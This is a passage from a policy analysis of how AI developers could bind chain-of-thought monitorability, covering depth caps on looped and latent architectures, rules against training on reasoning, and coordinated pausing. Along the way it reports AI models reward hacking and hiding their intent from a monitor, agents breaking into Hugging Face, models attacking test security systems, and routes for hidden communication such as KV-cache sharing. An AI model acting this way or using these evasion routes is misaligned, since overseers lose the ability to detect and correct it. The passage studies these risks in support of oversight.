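| Internal state fed across 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 8.9 million |

Sheffield and colleagues put the depth of every open-weight model that writes a chain of thought at 17,000 or below. Depth in these models has grown slowly for years because developers have mostly extended their reasoning by having them write more. The looped design in the table would be deeper than any of them, and the latent design would be hundreds of times deeper.

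A limit on depth is easier to write than a limit on monitorability. Developers can work out the depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the way they intend to run the model, so they don't have to agree on a set of tasks, a monitor, a false-positive rate or how hard to push the model. The model also can't affect the result by recognising that it is being tested.

Developers would still have to agree on how to calculate depth. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic calculator and got an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open-weight model that reasons in text. That is above the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give as the maximum for such models. A cap of 20,000 could therefore permit or forbid the same model depending on which figure was used. Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of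 some open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. This should remove much of the disagreement, and a company would reveal less about its design.

### What counts as readable

The choice of readable points can matter far more than the arithmetic. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, doesn't write one token after another. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a set of internal vectors. Engels and colleagues found that its depth was 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these intermediate states counted as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they counted as readable. (The higher figure assumes 48 revisions. The model normally makes 12 to 16.)

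The team then tested whether people could read the vectors. It reduced them to the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on capability benchmarks. The likely tokens were mostly the final words, or close to them. On an adapted version of OpenAI's monitorability tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

Sheffield and colleagues would nevertheless count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model. They treat a point as readable only if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned during pretraining to produce human-understandable material there. It must use only the tokens it learned in that way, apart from a few with obvious meanings, such as an end marker. Nobody must have modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data. DiffusionGemma's vectors fail because they aren't tokens. The conditions concern where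 the text came from, not how clear it is, so a developer can check them before training.

A cap based on this definition would rule out a model that seems about as monitorable as one the cap allows, and Google DeepMind could reasonably object. But Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how DiffusionGemma was built, and that a lot of reinforcement learning might make the vectors much harder to understand. Sheffield and colleagues also expect tools for reading internal states to work less well on larger models. A strict definition seems better for a rule that must apply before anyone can study the finished model, perhaps with a way to appeal once there is evidence.

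The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train a translator that turns a model's internal state into a long passage of English and then back into the internal state for the next step. The model would appear to reason in text. But if the passage preserved the state almost perfectly, the English would only encode the state, and its apparent meaning might have little to do with the reasoning.

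Sheffield and colleagues also consider a simpler definition, which counts any point as readable if the model passes only a small amount of information through it. This definition would require fewer judgements about training, but it would allow a model to reason in invented symbols unconnected to human language, which might be just as hard to monitor.

### Where depth misleads

Depth measures how much hidden reasoning is possible, but not whether a model does it or how well. A chain of thought can become garbled during reinforcement learning without any change in depth, and a smarter model can get more done in the same number of steps.

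An informal experiment with Astra suggests that this second problem may be serious. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, the LessWrong user MBaert (2026) had models solve long chains of simple arithmetic without written reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as its predecessor Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to half. Yet Pachocki had put the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some of Astra's success came from statistical shortcuts. Harder versions of the test lowered every model's score, but Astra still led by roughly a factor of three.

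One explanation is that depth is a poor guide to how much a model can work out without writing. Another is that Pachocki's figure covers the computation for a single token and leaves out a longer path between tokens. MBaert describes how such a path could arise. Transformers store some of their results for each token in a KV cache, which later tokens can use. Suppose a looped model makes ten loops per token but has room to store only five, so the sixth loop overwrites the first. The first loop on the next token can then read the sixth loop's result from the previous token, build on it, and pass it on in the same way. This hidden chain can grow for as long as the model writes tokens, even if they are filler.

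There is no public evidence that Astra works like this, and one commenter thought OpenAI's statements would border on lies if it did. But a cap on loops per token would allow such a design. Sheffield and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the longest hidden path across the whole run, so an agreement should probably do the same.

Even then, models can share internal states with little added depth. Suppose 1,000 agents, each with 100 layers, send their internal states to another 100-layer agent. The longest path goes through one sender and the receiver, so the depth is only 200 layers, although the receiver gets a thousand messages that no person can read. Redwood Research warns that sharing parts of the KV cache between agents could allow such hidden communication. The agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated on a message board, and investigators could read the messages afterwards.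 The investigators might have learned far less if the agents had exchanged internal states.

A shallow model could also pick up unwanted behaviour from a deep one through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's outputs. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a shallow model might learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text this way, even if it would not have learned to do so by itself. They suggest that companies disclose when they distil from deep models.

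The count also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth per layer, because some of its operations take many sequential steps but very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, also scores high, but in that case they think the design is somewhat concerning. A depth limit would therefore still require human judgement in such cases.

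### What Redwood Research asks developers to disclose

On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Redwood Research published a proposal with three requests. Redwood wants companies to be open about their designs but would let each decide how much hidden reasoning to allow.

The first proposal is for companies to report regularly, with external verification, on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning, or latent communication between copies of a model. Redwood Research suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, which would disclose relatively little about a company's designs. Companies would give the rough distribution of depths across their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Prototypes matter because a design that is hard to monitor is easier to abandon before a company builds a product around it, and because public research on monitorability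 can't keep up if it covers only released models. Since depth misses some kinds of communication, companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents exchange internal states or store them as shared memories.

Companies could supplement or replace depth with a comparison between a model's capability without a chain of thought and its overall capability. Redwood Research suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A company would estimate how much a change in architecture or training raises a model's score without a chain of thought and how much it raises the overall score, then compare the two increases with the historical pattern. If the two scores have usually risen by the same amount, a new architecture that added six points without a chain of thought but only two overall would depart from that pattern.

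This comparison would help spot a risky technique, because it would pick up a disproportionate jump in no-CoT capability that a depth figure missed. But the company has to train the model first, and the measurement is difficult because a model may underperform when it can't write out its reasoning, while fine-tuning it to perform better may teach it new skills. The comparison would also miss the loss of monitorability that comes with ordinary progress. If a smarter model improved on both scores at the usual rate, nothing would stand out, even though it could do more hidden reasoning than the model before it.

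The second request is that companies share evidence about how monitorable their near-frontier models are, and how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, judge whether the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, apart from trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new technique leads to a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

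The third request is that each company publish a policy explaining which architectures it thinks could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would convince it that such a design was still monitorable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Each company would also disclose roughly how much it is investing in these architectures, for example as a share of its research computing power and the number of researchers involved. Rivals could find this disclosure especially useful, because a company preparing to give up readable reasoning would probably have to move people and computing power to the project well before it had a model.

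A company could do everything Redwood Research asks and still build a model that reasons almost entirely in latent states. But if several companies published policies with the same depth limit, they would have something close to a shared bound without negotiating one.

### Whether any recurrence is too much

After the first press report on Astra's architecture, some critics argued that OpenAI had already crossed a line. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Adler wrote this before Pachocki's statement about depth.

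The red line against recurrence is hard to find in writing. The closest thing is a January 2026 brief in which the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, advises developers, "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", until other ways of understanding models provide similar insight. The Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. Developers may well have expected one another to avoid recurrence, but the brief doesn't forbid it.

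Pachocki's defence implies that total depth matters, whether it comes from loops or extra layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …*, an overview on LessWrong, takes the same view. Its author guesses that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because repeating the same layers restricts what the model can express. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, also thinks the reaction was overblown. He points to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44.

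Loops might even help a monitor. Some looped models can produce a valid token after any number of loops, so researchers can see what the model would have written after each loop. One commenter on the overview tried this with a small model, Ouro-2.6B. The extra loops left more than 95 percent of tokens unchanged, so a monitor could concentrate on the rest. However, many of the changes were only in phrasing, and a series of single tokens contains much less explanation than a written chain of thought.

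Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He was more worried that OpenAI could later greatly increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability completely.

There is good reason to treat loops differently from layers, even at equal depth. Extra layers make pretraining slower and more expensive, and a developer can't add more when it runs the finished model. With loops, it may be able to train the model mostly with a few and then run it with more. The research model Huginn could use 64 loops, although it had rarely done so in training. A cap would therefore have to cover the number of loops a model can readily use as well as the number its developer uses today.

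Adding more loops may not help much, though. According to the overview's AI-written summary of the research, the largest looped model so far uses only two loops, and some small models get worse after a handful. Whether the same holds for frontier models is unknown. If it does, fears of a race towards hundreds of loops are probably exaggerated.

The LessWrong essay *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues for forbidding all recurrence that bypasses language. Its author accepts the point about equal depth, but objects that a developer breaks a threshold rule only by exceeding a number, and nobody has agreed on that number. The author compares this to a speed limit without a number. The taboo on nuclear weapons covers even the smallest ones, although some are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Once countries accept small nuclear weapons, there is no obvious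 place to stop.

The thresholds people have suggested are far apart. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it performs fewer than 100,000 serial operations between readable steps. He put GPT-3 at about 400, so that model could have looped about 250 times before reaching his threshold. Geoffrey Irving thought this was a bad criterion and seems to have had hundreds of layers in mind. The units also differ, and Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, which is 20 times Roger's estimate for the same model.

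There is also little evidence about what extra depth does. One set of experiments on open-weight models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought. A separate rough estimate is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. The first figure would justify a tight cap and the second a much looser one. Both figures are uncertain and apply to adding layers, which probably helps a model more than looping does.

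A total ban on recurrence would avoid choosing a numerical limit, but it is hard to decide which models the ban should cover. Some models, including those with the Mamba architecture, normally carry an internal state from token to token. An equivalent calculation can run mostly in parallel, so their depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Kimi-K3 has layers of a related type. A ban would have to include these models or make exceptions for them, and the obvious way to define the exceptions is by depth. A total ban would also require OpenAI to give up the reported design of its flagship model, so OpenAI would be less likely to sign.

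The clearest place for a categorical rule is probably between looping within one token and passing unreadable states from token to token. In the simplified example, that is the difference between 280 and 100,000 layers. Developers could ban long hidden chains across tokens and set a numerical cap on depth for everything else. The essay describes a similar approach in sports, where authorities ban doping itself but use numerical limits to detect it.

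A cap on depth would be easier for everyone to use if it were a multiple of a named open-weight model's depth. Pachocki's "factor of two" of GPT-4's depth is another candidate, since OpenAI has already said publicly that it is within it. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so its rivals couldn't apply the limit to themselves. The limit may also be too generous, because Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

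### Keeping training away from the chain of thought

The norm against penalising the content of a chain of thought goes back to a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed automated tests. The model found ways to cheat, such as making the program exit early so that some tests never ran, and it often wrote down its intention to cheat beforehand. The researchers then added a monitor that read the chain of thought and reduced the reward when it found signs of cheating.

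With enough training, the model stopped writing down its intention to cheat but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor no longer detected it. The developer ended up with less cheating overall but was far less able to find what remained. This can leave the developer worse off, because a developer that sees a model exploit a faulty test can fix the test.

OpenAI's proposed remedy was to train only against monitors that see a model's outputs and not its reasoning. The company says its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum advises against training chains of thought to "look nice" but allows training them to produce better outputs and actions. It declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because companies might then feel pressure to tidy them up.

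The Forum leaves room for exceptions here too. It gives the example that future research might show that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good results, improves safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. It is sensible for researchers to keep this possibility in mind, but such an exception would leave a large gap in a binding rule, because developers could describe almost any training on the chain of thought as an attempt to improve the reasoning.

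Even perfect compliance might not be enough. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn to obscure its reasoning even when graders see only its outputs. This can happen in two ways. A model trained to give safe-looking answers may generalise to writing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, because the answer builds on it, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too. Drori and colleagues developed a countermeasure for each, and together these gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. A rule could require such measures, but it would have to allow developers to adopt better ones.

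Developers can also put pressure on the chain of thought through their own decisions. Suppose a monitor flags a model's reasoning, and the team adjusts the training and tries again until the flags stop. Although no grader has seen the reasoning, the team has selected a model whose reasoning does not set off the monitor. Sheffield and colleagues list this kind of repeated adjustment among the routine pressures on models to stop showing misaligned thoughts. It would be hard to forbid because developers use monitors to find and correct problems.

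A company can also break the rule without meaning to. In the clearest documented case, Anthropic, which takes monitorability seriously, unintentionally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought. The mistake is easy to make because graders often work from a transcript of what the model did, and someone has to make sure the transcript leaves out the reasoning. A large training programme uses many different tasks and graders, so one faulty setting can go unnoticed for a long time. By the time the company finds it, the model may be finished, and later models may have learned from its outputs. A promise not to train on the chain of thought therefore gives little assurance unless the developer also looks for such mistakes and discloses them.

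### How the two kinds of rule compare

The rule "don't train on the chain of thought" is simpler to explain than a depth limit but less clear in practice. It leaves open what counts as the chain of thought when models mix reasoning with tool calls and messages, and how much indirect training pressure is too much. A depth limit needs a long technical definition, but once developers accept it, most designs clearly meet it or clearly exceed it. Developers also can't build a much deeper model by accident, because engineers have to design it that way.

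Developers would probably give up less under the training rule than under a depth limit. A developer that follows the training rule loses some early improvement in behaviour and perhaps the benefits of process supervision, but it keeps a valuable tool for finding faults in its own training. OpenAI adopted the practice without waiting for an agreement. The sacrifice under a depth limit could become much larger. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, though a reader of the LessWrong overview put the gain in one recent looped model at only about 30 percent. Kahn also notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to copy through distillation, so a company might want to do it even if it saved no computing power.

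A depth limit would not stop a model from learning to write euphemisms, leave out its intentions or slide into private jargon, and the training rule would not help with a model that does not need to write out its reasoning. Neither rule would stop a decline in monitorability caused by greater capability. Pachocki told reporters in September that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

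A requirement that the chain of thought stay in clear English might cover some of these gaps, but the easiest way to meet it would be to train the chain of thought to look like clear English, which the training rule is meant to prevent. Sheffield and colleagues think a little pressure of this kind might do more good than harm, but on balance they weakly oppose the requirement.

If developers could agree on only one of the two rules, the depth limit would probably be the better choice. A company can correct a faulty grader before its next training run, but it would find it much harder to abandon an architecture that its products depended on and its rivals had copied. Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that chains of thought will be easier to keep legible and faithful under heavy reinforcement learning if models stay shallow. Even a perfect training rule would protect little in a model that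 could do most of its thinking without words, while a shallow model would still get some benefit from an imperfect one.

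## What an agreement would have to specify

Besides setting a minimum detection rate or a cap on depth, developers would have to agree on which models to cover, when to test them, what to compare the results with, and what happens when a model fails. A company that makes a promise on its own can leave most of this open, but rivals that slow down in return for a promise need to know what it commits the other side to.

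### What OpenAI has promised by itself

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September around the release of Astra, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars were in place. He did not tie any of this to a level of monitorability. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the essay contains no numerical trigger, duration or negotiated enforcement.

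The idea of a level comes from the limit on lost monitoring in Astra's system card, released at the launch three days earlier. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company did not explain how to define the limit. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, again without giving a number.

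Pachocki's essay describes a response but doesn't say what level of monitoring would trigger it, and the system card sets a limit but gives no figure for it. Even together, these statements are not a promise to stop scaling once monitoring falls to a certain level. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a level since.

OpenAI has been more specific about cybersecurity than about the limit on monitoring. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which puts a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Applying this condition took expert judgement as well as benchmarks, and people can disagree about what "many" means. But outsiders know what they are disagreeing about, which they don't with the limit on monitoring.

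It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has made a comparable promise about monitoring. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues did not commit any of them to one.

The table lists the clauses an agreement would need, with the closest thing OpenAI has said on its own.

| Clause | OpenAI's closest statement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | It monitors everything Astra writes and does, including its CoT | Other models and prototypes |
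| Timing of tests | Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use | Whether a loss of monitorability could block a model |
| Baseline | It compares new models with their predecessors | Whether small losses may add up |
| Trigger | It will accept a loss of monitoring only up to a limit | The limit |
| Duty on crossing | It will withhold scaling, or slow or stop work | Which work, and for how long |
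| Substitute evidence | Another way to show that alignment carries over to new situations | What would count |
| Revision | Its leadership makes final decisions under its safety framework | Whether outsiders have a say |
| Exit | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Who judges the rival |

### Coordinated pausing as a template

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a useful template, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. The paper proposes a five-step scheme for what developers should do when one of them discovers that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme for capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons, but say that other safety evaluations could in principle trigger it.

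| Step | In the original scheme | With a monitorability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluate | Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities | They test how reliably a specified monitor detects misbehaviour |
| 2. Pause individually | The developer of a failing model stops work on it and on similar models | The same, for a model below the bound |
| 3. Pause together | Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models | They stop work on models that share the likely cause |
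| 4. Investigate | The developer contains and analyses the model and adds safeguards | It also finds out why monitorability fell and tries to restore it |
| 5. Resume | Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold | Work restarts once monitoring, or an accepted substitute, is good enough |

The third step is the hardest to carry over. Alaga and Schuett suggest that models could count as similar because of their architecture, size, training data or computing power, and leave the definition to later research. If heavy looping had made a model hard to monitor, developers could pause their other heavily looped models. If greater capability was the cause, every equally capable model would be similar, and the pause would cover all frontier models. But if the cause was that one company had let a grader see the chain of thought, its failure would be little evidence about other companies'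 models. An agreement could therefore start with a short automatic pause for everyone and extend it only for models that share the cause.

The scheme also asks developers to stop publishing related research during a pause, so that others can't quickly build the same dangerous capability. For monitorability this would be partly counterproductive. Keeping an efficient way to reason without text secret slows down imitators, but rivals who don't know that it reduced monitorability could make the same mistake. Developers could share their measurements and the general cause of the loss while keeping the technical details private.

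Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, all hire the same auditor and pause when it tells them to, or be legally required to pause. They find the shared auditor particularly promising, partly because every model would face the same tests and thresholds. This consistency matters even more for a monitorability bound than for a capability threshold.

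### Which models, and when to test them

Released models are the easiest to cover because they are publicly known. But the news site Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders, in a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November 2026, warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Internal models also do much of the work on the next generation of AI, so an agreement limited to released models would miss some of the places where undetected misbehaviour could do the most harm.

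Redwood Research's definition of a near-frontier model would cover these. It compares internal models with public ones, so it would also still work if developers became more secretive. If they all delayed their releases, the public benchmark would stop rising and the agreement would cover more internal models.

The definition has a possible loophole. Redwood Research limits it to general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a variety of tasks such as mathematics, coding and writing, in order to leave out specialised image generators. A developer might argue that a model trained only to write code and run experiments isn't general-purpose either, although that is the kind of model an overseer would worry about. Naming the exempt types would be safer.

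Redwood Research's six-month interval is a reasonable minimum frequency for tests, but monitorability can change sooner. Within about three months of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors. An agreement should probably add tests at fixed points in training and before a model gets wider internal access. Lehane's description of Astra's alignment evaluation shows that a developer can test a model before widening internal access.

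The agreement would also have to specify what happens when testers don't finish. AISI ran out of time for its agentic monitorability tests on Astra, and OpenAI released the model anyway. If an unfinished test has no consequences, a developer in a hurry benefits from giving testers access late. Developers could agree on a minimum testing period and treat a missing result as a reason to delay the release.

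### The baseline

Developers can set the bound as an absolute score or as a permitted loss from some baseline. With a permitted loss, the choice of baseline may matter more than the size of the loss. If each developer's baseline is the model it has when it signs, a developer that expects an agreement has a reason to release a less monitorable model first.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A monitorability baseline set by "current models" would therefore be lower after a year of negotiation than at the start. Developers could avoid this by basing it on models from before the talks began, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its contemporaries.

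Developers would have to keep the baseline models available, because an old score is of little use once the monitor has improved. Suppose a baseline model scored 0.90 with an older monitor, and a new model scores 0.90 with a better one. If the baseline model would score 0.94 with the better monitor, the new model is harder to monitor, because it scores 0.04 lower with the same monitor.

### The trigger

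Developers have to agree on what monitorability means before they can agree on a numerical bound for it. AISI published two slightly different definitions on the same day in December. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model whose destructive actions always set off an alarm might do well on the first definition but badly on the second, if nobody could tell whether it was doing its best on safety research. The second definition seems better for an agreement, but it is harder to turn into a score.

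An agreement could take effect when a developer can't make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case in two parts. The developer first shows that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without its chain of thought, then shows that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability the chain of thought makes possible. If failing either part triggered the agreement, a model wouldn't be stopped merely for getting better at harmless mental arithmetic. AISI's measurement of how much competition mathematics Astra can do without writing could justify further tests, but it couldn't determine whether the agreement takes effect.

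The agreement would have to say how hard testers should try to make a model evade its monitor. Redwood Research sketches four levels: a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, optimised instructions, some fine-tuning, and heavy training in covert misbehaviour. A model could pass the first and fail the third. Fine-tuning is more informative than instructions because it may still work when a model is deliberately underperforming, but a failure after fine-tuning mostly shows what the model could learn to do. Developers might reasonably require a pause after failures at the lower levels and extra safeguards after failures at the higher ones.

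Alaga and Schuett want a very high danger threshold, because a pause is so disruptive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave open how to balance the two. False alarms are a bigger problem in a joint scheme than for one company. Suppose four developers each test two models a year, all eight models should pass, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing through bad luck. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent.

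If developers count a failure only after a second independent test confirms it, the yearly chance of a false alarm drops to about 2 percent. But developers would also miss more real failures. A test that catches 80 percent of the models below the bound would catch only 64 percent of them twice in a row. As a compromise, the agreement could require the developer to restrict the model after one failure and other companies to pause only after two.

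### What crossing the bound requires

"Pause" can mean very different things. After its two-week pause following the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI chose what to stop, wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. That may have been responsible, but a rival that had stopped in return would have wanted more say in those decisions.

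In the coordinated pausing scheme, a developer stops training the failing model, stops deploying it, restricts access to similar models it has already released, and holds back related publications. If an agreement stopped only deployment, a developer could keep making the model more capable and use it internally. If it stopped all work on the model, nobody could investigate or repair it, so developers would have to list the work that may continue.

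A developer cannot restrict a model once it has published the trained parameters, so Alaga and Schuett argue that participants should not release frontier models openly. A less sweeping rule would require developers to finish the monitorability tests before any open release. Alaga and Schuett also relay advice to plan other uses for idle computing power and not to promise release dates. This could help a good deal, since a company that has announced a launch will find it much harder to stop.

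A developer that crosses the bound would presumably try to restore monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a late stage of training that rewards mutual information between a model's chain of thought and its output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less monitorable by compressing it, training it against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It is too early to say whether it would repair a frontier model that had become hard to monitor through greater capability.

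The method also trains the chain of thought directly, although it doesn't use a monitor's verdict as the reward. It would therefore violate a rule that forbade any training on the chain of thought. An agreement with both such a rule and a minimum score could require a developer to repair its model while banning one of the more promising ways to do so. A narrow exception for approved repair methods, with new tests afterwards, would avoid this.

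Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the safety threshold, at which work can restart, higher than the danger threshold, at which it must pause. If the pause were at 0.85 and the restart at 0.90, for example, a developer could not resume work by making small adjustments until the model barely passed 0.85, and ordinary measurement error would be less likely to stop and start the work repeatedly. The model might also have to pass a wider set of tests than the one it failed.

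### Evidence that could replace readable reasoning

An agreement should allow for better methods of oversight. OpenAI's system card says the results for Astra underscore the need for ways to audit alignment beyond examining the chain of thought. But a vague clause risks letting a developer switch to a new method because its model failed the old one.

OpenAI's reasoning about Astra shows how this could happen. The company accepted that the model was harder to monitor but was confident in releasing it because it behaved better. One of its tests used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it can't fully replace monitoring, which is meant to catch what such tests miss. Since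 Astra often notices that it is being tested, developers should be wary of an agreement that lets good test behaviour make up for a failed monitor.

A stricter clause would require developers to name acceptable substitutes for the CoT monitor in advance and test both on the same misbehaviour. The tests should include cases where the model's actions reveal little. A substitute should also help investigators understand misbehaviour afterwards, as the chain of thought did after the Hugging Face incident.

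Redwood Research describes a suitable test for this, the auditing game. Researchers build a model with a known misalignment, and auditors try to work out what it does wrong, what motivates it, when the behaviour appears and what in training caused it. Redwood Research proposes such games for comparing architectures and training methods. Developers could also give one group of auditors the chain of thought and another the proposed substitute, and see whether the second group does as well. The games are laborious, and it is hard to build a realistic misaligned model whose correct diagnosis is known, so developers would use this test to approve a method rather than to check every release.

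Schulz's two-part argument also shows when a substitute for chain-of-thought monitoring is needed. If a model can do serious harm without writing out its reasoning, a better monitor can't restore the safety case.

### Revising the bound

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases but expects it to decline as models become more intelligent. Developers will therefore face pressure to loosen a bound that their models meet easily at first, probably when one of them has an impressive new model that fails it. In her account of safety checkpoints, Rodriguez complains that each company sets its own limits, grades its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. A joint agreement would have the same fault if the parties could loosen it as soon as it constrained one of them.

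Developers could reduce the temptation to loosen the bounds by agreeing that changes never apply to a model already in testing. They could also make loosening harder than tightening. For example, a majority could raise the minimum score, but lowering it would require unanimity and outside evidence. Redwood Research asks companies to publish any changes to their own architecture policies, and developers should also publish any changes to the shared bounds.

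Requiring unanimity for changes risks leaving everyone stuck with a test that no longer works. A regular review, with the old bound staying in force until the parties adopt a new one, would be better than an expiry date. If the bound could expire, any developer that disliked it could escape it by prolonging the talks.

### Promises that depend on rivals

How well an agreement binds developers depends on its exit clause. A developer that could leave without notice might wait until it had a powerful but unmonitorable model ready, then withdraw and release it. A notice period about as long as a major training project would help prevent this, provided that the agreement still covered models begun before the period ended.

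Companies will also want to leave an agreement, or at least relax their commitments, if others don't comply. OpenAI's 2025 framework already lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

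Anthropic's condition most weakens a promise to pause alone when the race is close, because no developer then has a significant lead, so none has to stop. That is a bad time to lose the promise, but the condition need not prevent a joint pause. If all the leading developers stop together, a company without a lead can stop without falling behind. A developer that won't promise to pause alone may therefore still be willing to join an agreement.

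A condition like OpenAI's makes signing less risky for a company because rivals can't exploit its restraint. Would-be cheats also know that their advantage won't last. But if any rival's lapse frees everyone from the agreement, one careless release could end it.

An agreement would have to specify how far the other developers may lower their standards when one falls short. Suppose three developers promise a recall of at least 0.90 and one falls to 0.85. If this releases the others from any limit, they might let their models fall to 0.60, and the developer that lapsed would have little reason to restore its own recall. A better clause would give that developer 60 days to recover. After that, the others could go down to 0.85 but no further, and they would have to return to 0.90 when it did. An absolute minimum of 0.80 would limit how far repeated rounds of matching could lower everyone's recall.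 These numbers are only illustrative.

The clause must also say whose conduct counts and who establishes the facts. A lapse by a company far from the frontier is a poor reason for the leaders to relax their own bounds. A news story should not be enough evidence either, given how quickly the first report about Astra's architecture led people to fear the worst. Alaga and Schuett note that a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause to catch up. If poor monitorability were the trigger, it could do this by deliberately training a model that was hard to read. Limiting the clause to near-frontier models would make this expensive, and the company responsible could face the longest pause.

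Making the bound conditional on who joins is safer than making it conditional on how rivals later behave. Developers could agree that the bound takes effect only once certain named companies have signed, so that nobody has to go first. Many treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries ratify them. If every named company must sign, a single holdout could stop the bound from ever taking effect, so it might be wiser to require most of the leading developers than all of them.

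### What existed by December 2026

AI developers appear not to have agreed on a joint numerical bound on monitorability by early December 2026. Pachocki told reporters in September that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards", Axios reported. Lehane named monitoring as the most urgent area for companies to agree on standards. The Frontier Model Forum had already recommended developing standards for measuring CoT monitorability. According to TNW, the EU's code of practice turns monitorability reporting into a filing to the AI Office, which could give regulators information to base a limit on.

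AISI may take the next step. In a November letter, its leaders promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, transparency about automated research and risk management. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the institute should publish proposals for international technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to mandate requirements and hopes its work with industry could later inform formal standards. Such drafts could settle the definitions, the timing and perhaps the tests, but developers would still have to choose the threshold and decide what to give up when a model falls below it.

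## Checking whether developers comply

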